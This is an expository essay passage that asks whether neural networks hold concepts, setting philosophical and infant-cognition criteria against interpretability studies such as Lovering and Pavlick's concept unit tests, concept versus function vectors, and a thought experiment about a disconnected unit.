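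In a 1978 paper, Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which are psychological states that help to produce beliefs but are cut off from conscious awareness and from most other inferences. His main example was grammar. Suppose a grammatical rule stored in a speaker's mind leads them to judge certain sentences wrong, and they also believe that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken. They still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule affects their judgements of sentences but can't be combined with their other beliefs. They could draw that conclusion if they had learned the rule from a textbook.

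Infants can't tell anyone what they are aware of, so only the part about inference helps much with them. An infant whose information about a hidden toy affects how long it looks, but not where it reaches, may be in something like a subdoxastic state.

### Tests on neural networks

Some researchers who study networks also require a concept to have effects. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable in different contexts. They would say that a single network unit corresponds to the concept of blue if it responds to the word "blue" and little else, and if changing it pushes the output towards or away from blue things. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) similarly requires a unit to be active when the concept applies and to play the concept's functional role.

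*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned criteria proposed by Jerry Fodor into four tests. Lovering and Pavlick created pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, three of which had already been trained on other pictures.

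The networks did well on three of the tests:

- **Grounding.** A system has to name pictures by the properties that define each class. The networks were right about 98% of the time. When 99% of the training pictures in each class shared a colour, the three pretrained networks still scored about 75% on pictures that broke the link, compared with 5.6% for guessing.
- **Types.** A probe that learns to detect a property such as "vertical" in some classes has to detect it in new combinations. This worked well when the probe had seen the property in many classes, and less well, at about 75%, when it had seen only one.
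- **Modularity.** Removing information about one property, such as layout, has to leave the others readable. It mostly did.

In the fourth test, the researchers removed the information about one property and had each network predict the class. Without information about layout, a network should have confused classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed, because the classes they predicted still had the correct layout far more often than chance.

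The names therefore didn't seem to depend on this information, even though it was readable and separable. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "dax" as a whole as well as its parts, and use only the whole when it names the picture. The removal may also have missed other copies of the information. Removing more directions worsened performance on every property, so it didn't settle the matter.

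The test has another weakness. The names came from a linear classifier that the researchers had trained on each network's activations, and three of the networks had never been trained to name these classes. For those three, the failure shows that two external readouts relied on different information, but it is weak evidence about what the network's own later computation would have used.

### Later tests with mixed results

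Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, such as opposites, in four language models. They gave the models examples of each relation in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They ranked the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, by how consistently each head's activity reflected the relation across the three formats. They also ranked the heads by how much transplanting a head's activity from a normal prompt into a scrambled one raised the probability of the right answer. In all four models, no head was in the top five of both rankings.

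The researchers summed the activity of the top heads in each ranking, then steered the models with the results: a "concept vector" from the consistent heads and a "function vector" from the heads with the largest effects. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty" after a mixture of opposites and French translations. Before steering, it gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which piece of text gained the most probability, in percentage points.

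| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The concept vector carried the relation from one format to another, as a concept should, while the function vector carried the format along with it. Yet the heads behind the concept vector had little effect when the researchers transplanted them one at a time. These heads may normally work together in a way this test misses. Or the model may hold the more general information in a usable form but rely mostly on something else.

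Other recent tests found general information that does affect answers. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes groups of directions in a language model's middle layers. Transplanting activations along these directions from one context to another had nearly as much effect as transplanting them within the same context, and far more than transplanting activations along random directions.

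Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, replaced one concept with another inside models that handle images, which changed several kinds of answer, including some that required multi-step reasoning. They chose which directions to change based on each direction's average effect on the model's final activations, so the method is suited to finding information that the model uses and would tend to miss an unused feature. In a training run, concepts became readable early, but the model only later became reliable at selecting the ones relevant to a question.

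Together, these results make it harder to conclude from Lovering and Pavlick that networks in general lack causally effective concepts. They also show that a feature can pass a test of generality and still do poorly on a test of use.

### Applying the standards to features

Suppose the animal-naming network also predicts where each animal will be a second later, and uses the direction the animal faces only for that prediction. If its predictions were right for many animals, poses and styles of picture, it could have a concept of facing left by the standard that Spelke, Baillargeon and Carey apply to infants' looking. Haith's objection would still apply until someone had ruled out simpler cues, such as the empty space that photographers often leave in front of an animal.

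Karmiloff-Smith would place this knowledge inside a single procedure. Stich would liken it to the stored rule of grammar. It might pass Carruthers's weaker test if the network could combine "facing left" with any animal when making predictions, but it probably wouldn't pass Evans's. Munakata and colleagues would describe it as knowledge that supports one task and not another. Anyone who credits 5-month-olds with object permanence because of their looking should be willing to credit this network with a concept of direction, if its predictions generalise as widely. Conversely, if ignoring direction when naming animals counts against the network, reaching to the wrong place should count against the infant.

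Researchers may find it hard to tell whether a feature serves only one task, because the answer can depend on how they divide up the activations. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied networks whose individual units seemed to contribute to several tasks. When they removed groups of directions instead of units, they could impair either of two tasks while sparing the other.

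A different network might ignore direction in ordinary photographs but rely on it when a tree hides the animal's head. The philosophical tests are fairly favourable to this feature because they concern what a system is able to do. Someone who has never wondered whether snails sleep can still have the concepts of a snail and of sleep. If the network could combine the feature with a wide range of other information without further training, its lack of use in ordinary photographs would not count against it.

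Psychologists could credit an unused feature as a concept only after finding a task that brings it into use. This happened with infants when researchers began to measure looking as well as searching. Researchers may not yet have found such a task for the grouping of animals in 2-month-olds' brains.

The idle unit, with its zero weights, has no such undiscovered use. A probe might still read the direction from it for new animals, and removing it would leave other properties readable, so it could satisfy Lovering and Pavlick's requirements for types and modularity. But it fails every standard that depends on what the system does. No behaviour can generalise from it, and the network can't combine it with anything. On Munakata and colleagues' account, the unit's information would be too weak for every task, however strongly the unit responded, because no task can use it. The unit isn't a subdoxastic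 state either, since Stich's category was for states that help to produce beliefs.

### Can a disconnected feature still be a concept?

The best argument for crediting a network with a concept on the basis of an unused feature starts from a feature the network once used. Suppose one unit learned to recognise which way an animal faces in photographs, cartoons and silhouettes, and the network used this to predict movement. A researcher then sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, but the unit still responds to the same pictures as before. If the network had the concept before the change, it seems odd that it could lose it when its recognition of direction is unaffected. Similarly, a person who becomes paralysed and can no longer open doors still has the concept of a door.

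*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) holds that conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms features that connect the diverse manifestations of a single thing or property. This standard supports the argument above because, taken literally, it concerns how the feature forms, and disconnecting the unit doesn't undo that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also points out that if mental representation consists in carrying information, a probe's findings are directly relevant to what a model represents.

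Psychologists sometimes credit people with memories that don't show in their current behaviour. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recall them. One could test the disconnected unit the same way, by training the network on a new task involving direction. If it needed far fewer examples than a similar network without the unit, it would have kept something useful from its earlier training.

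A paralysed person can still think about doors, remember them and ask someone to open one, which weakens the comparison with the disconnected unit. The unit is more like brain tissue that still responds to doors but has lost its connections to everything else. Faster relearning would show that the unit is a good starting point for a concept, but training would have reconnected it by the time the network passed the test. The argument is also weaker for a feature that was never used, such as one copied from the input, because there was no earlier ability to preserve.

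The answer depends largely on whether having a concept requires only the ability to sort things or also the ability to use the result. The idle unit may not meet even the weaker requirement. Its activation separates left-facing animals from right-facing ones, but only someone reading the unit from outside the network can sort the animals by direction.
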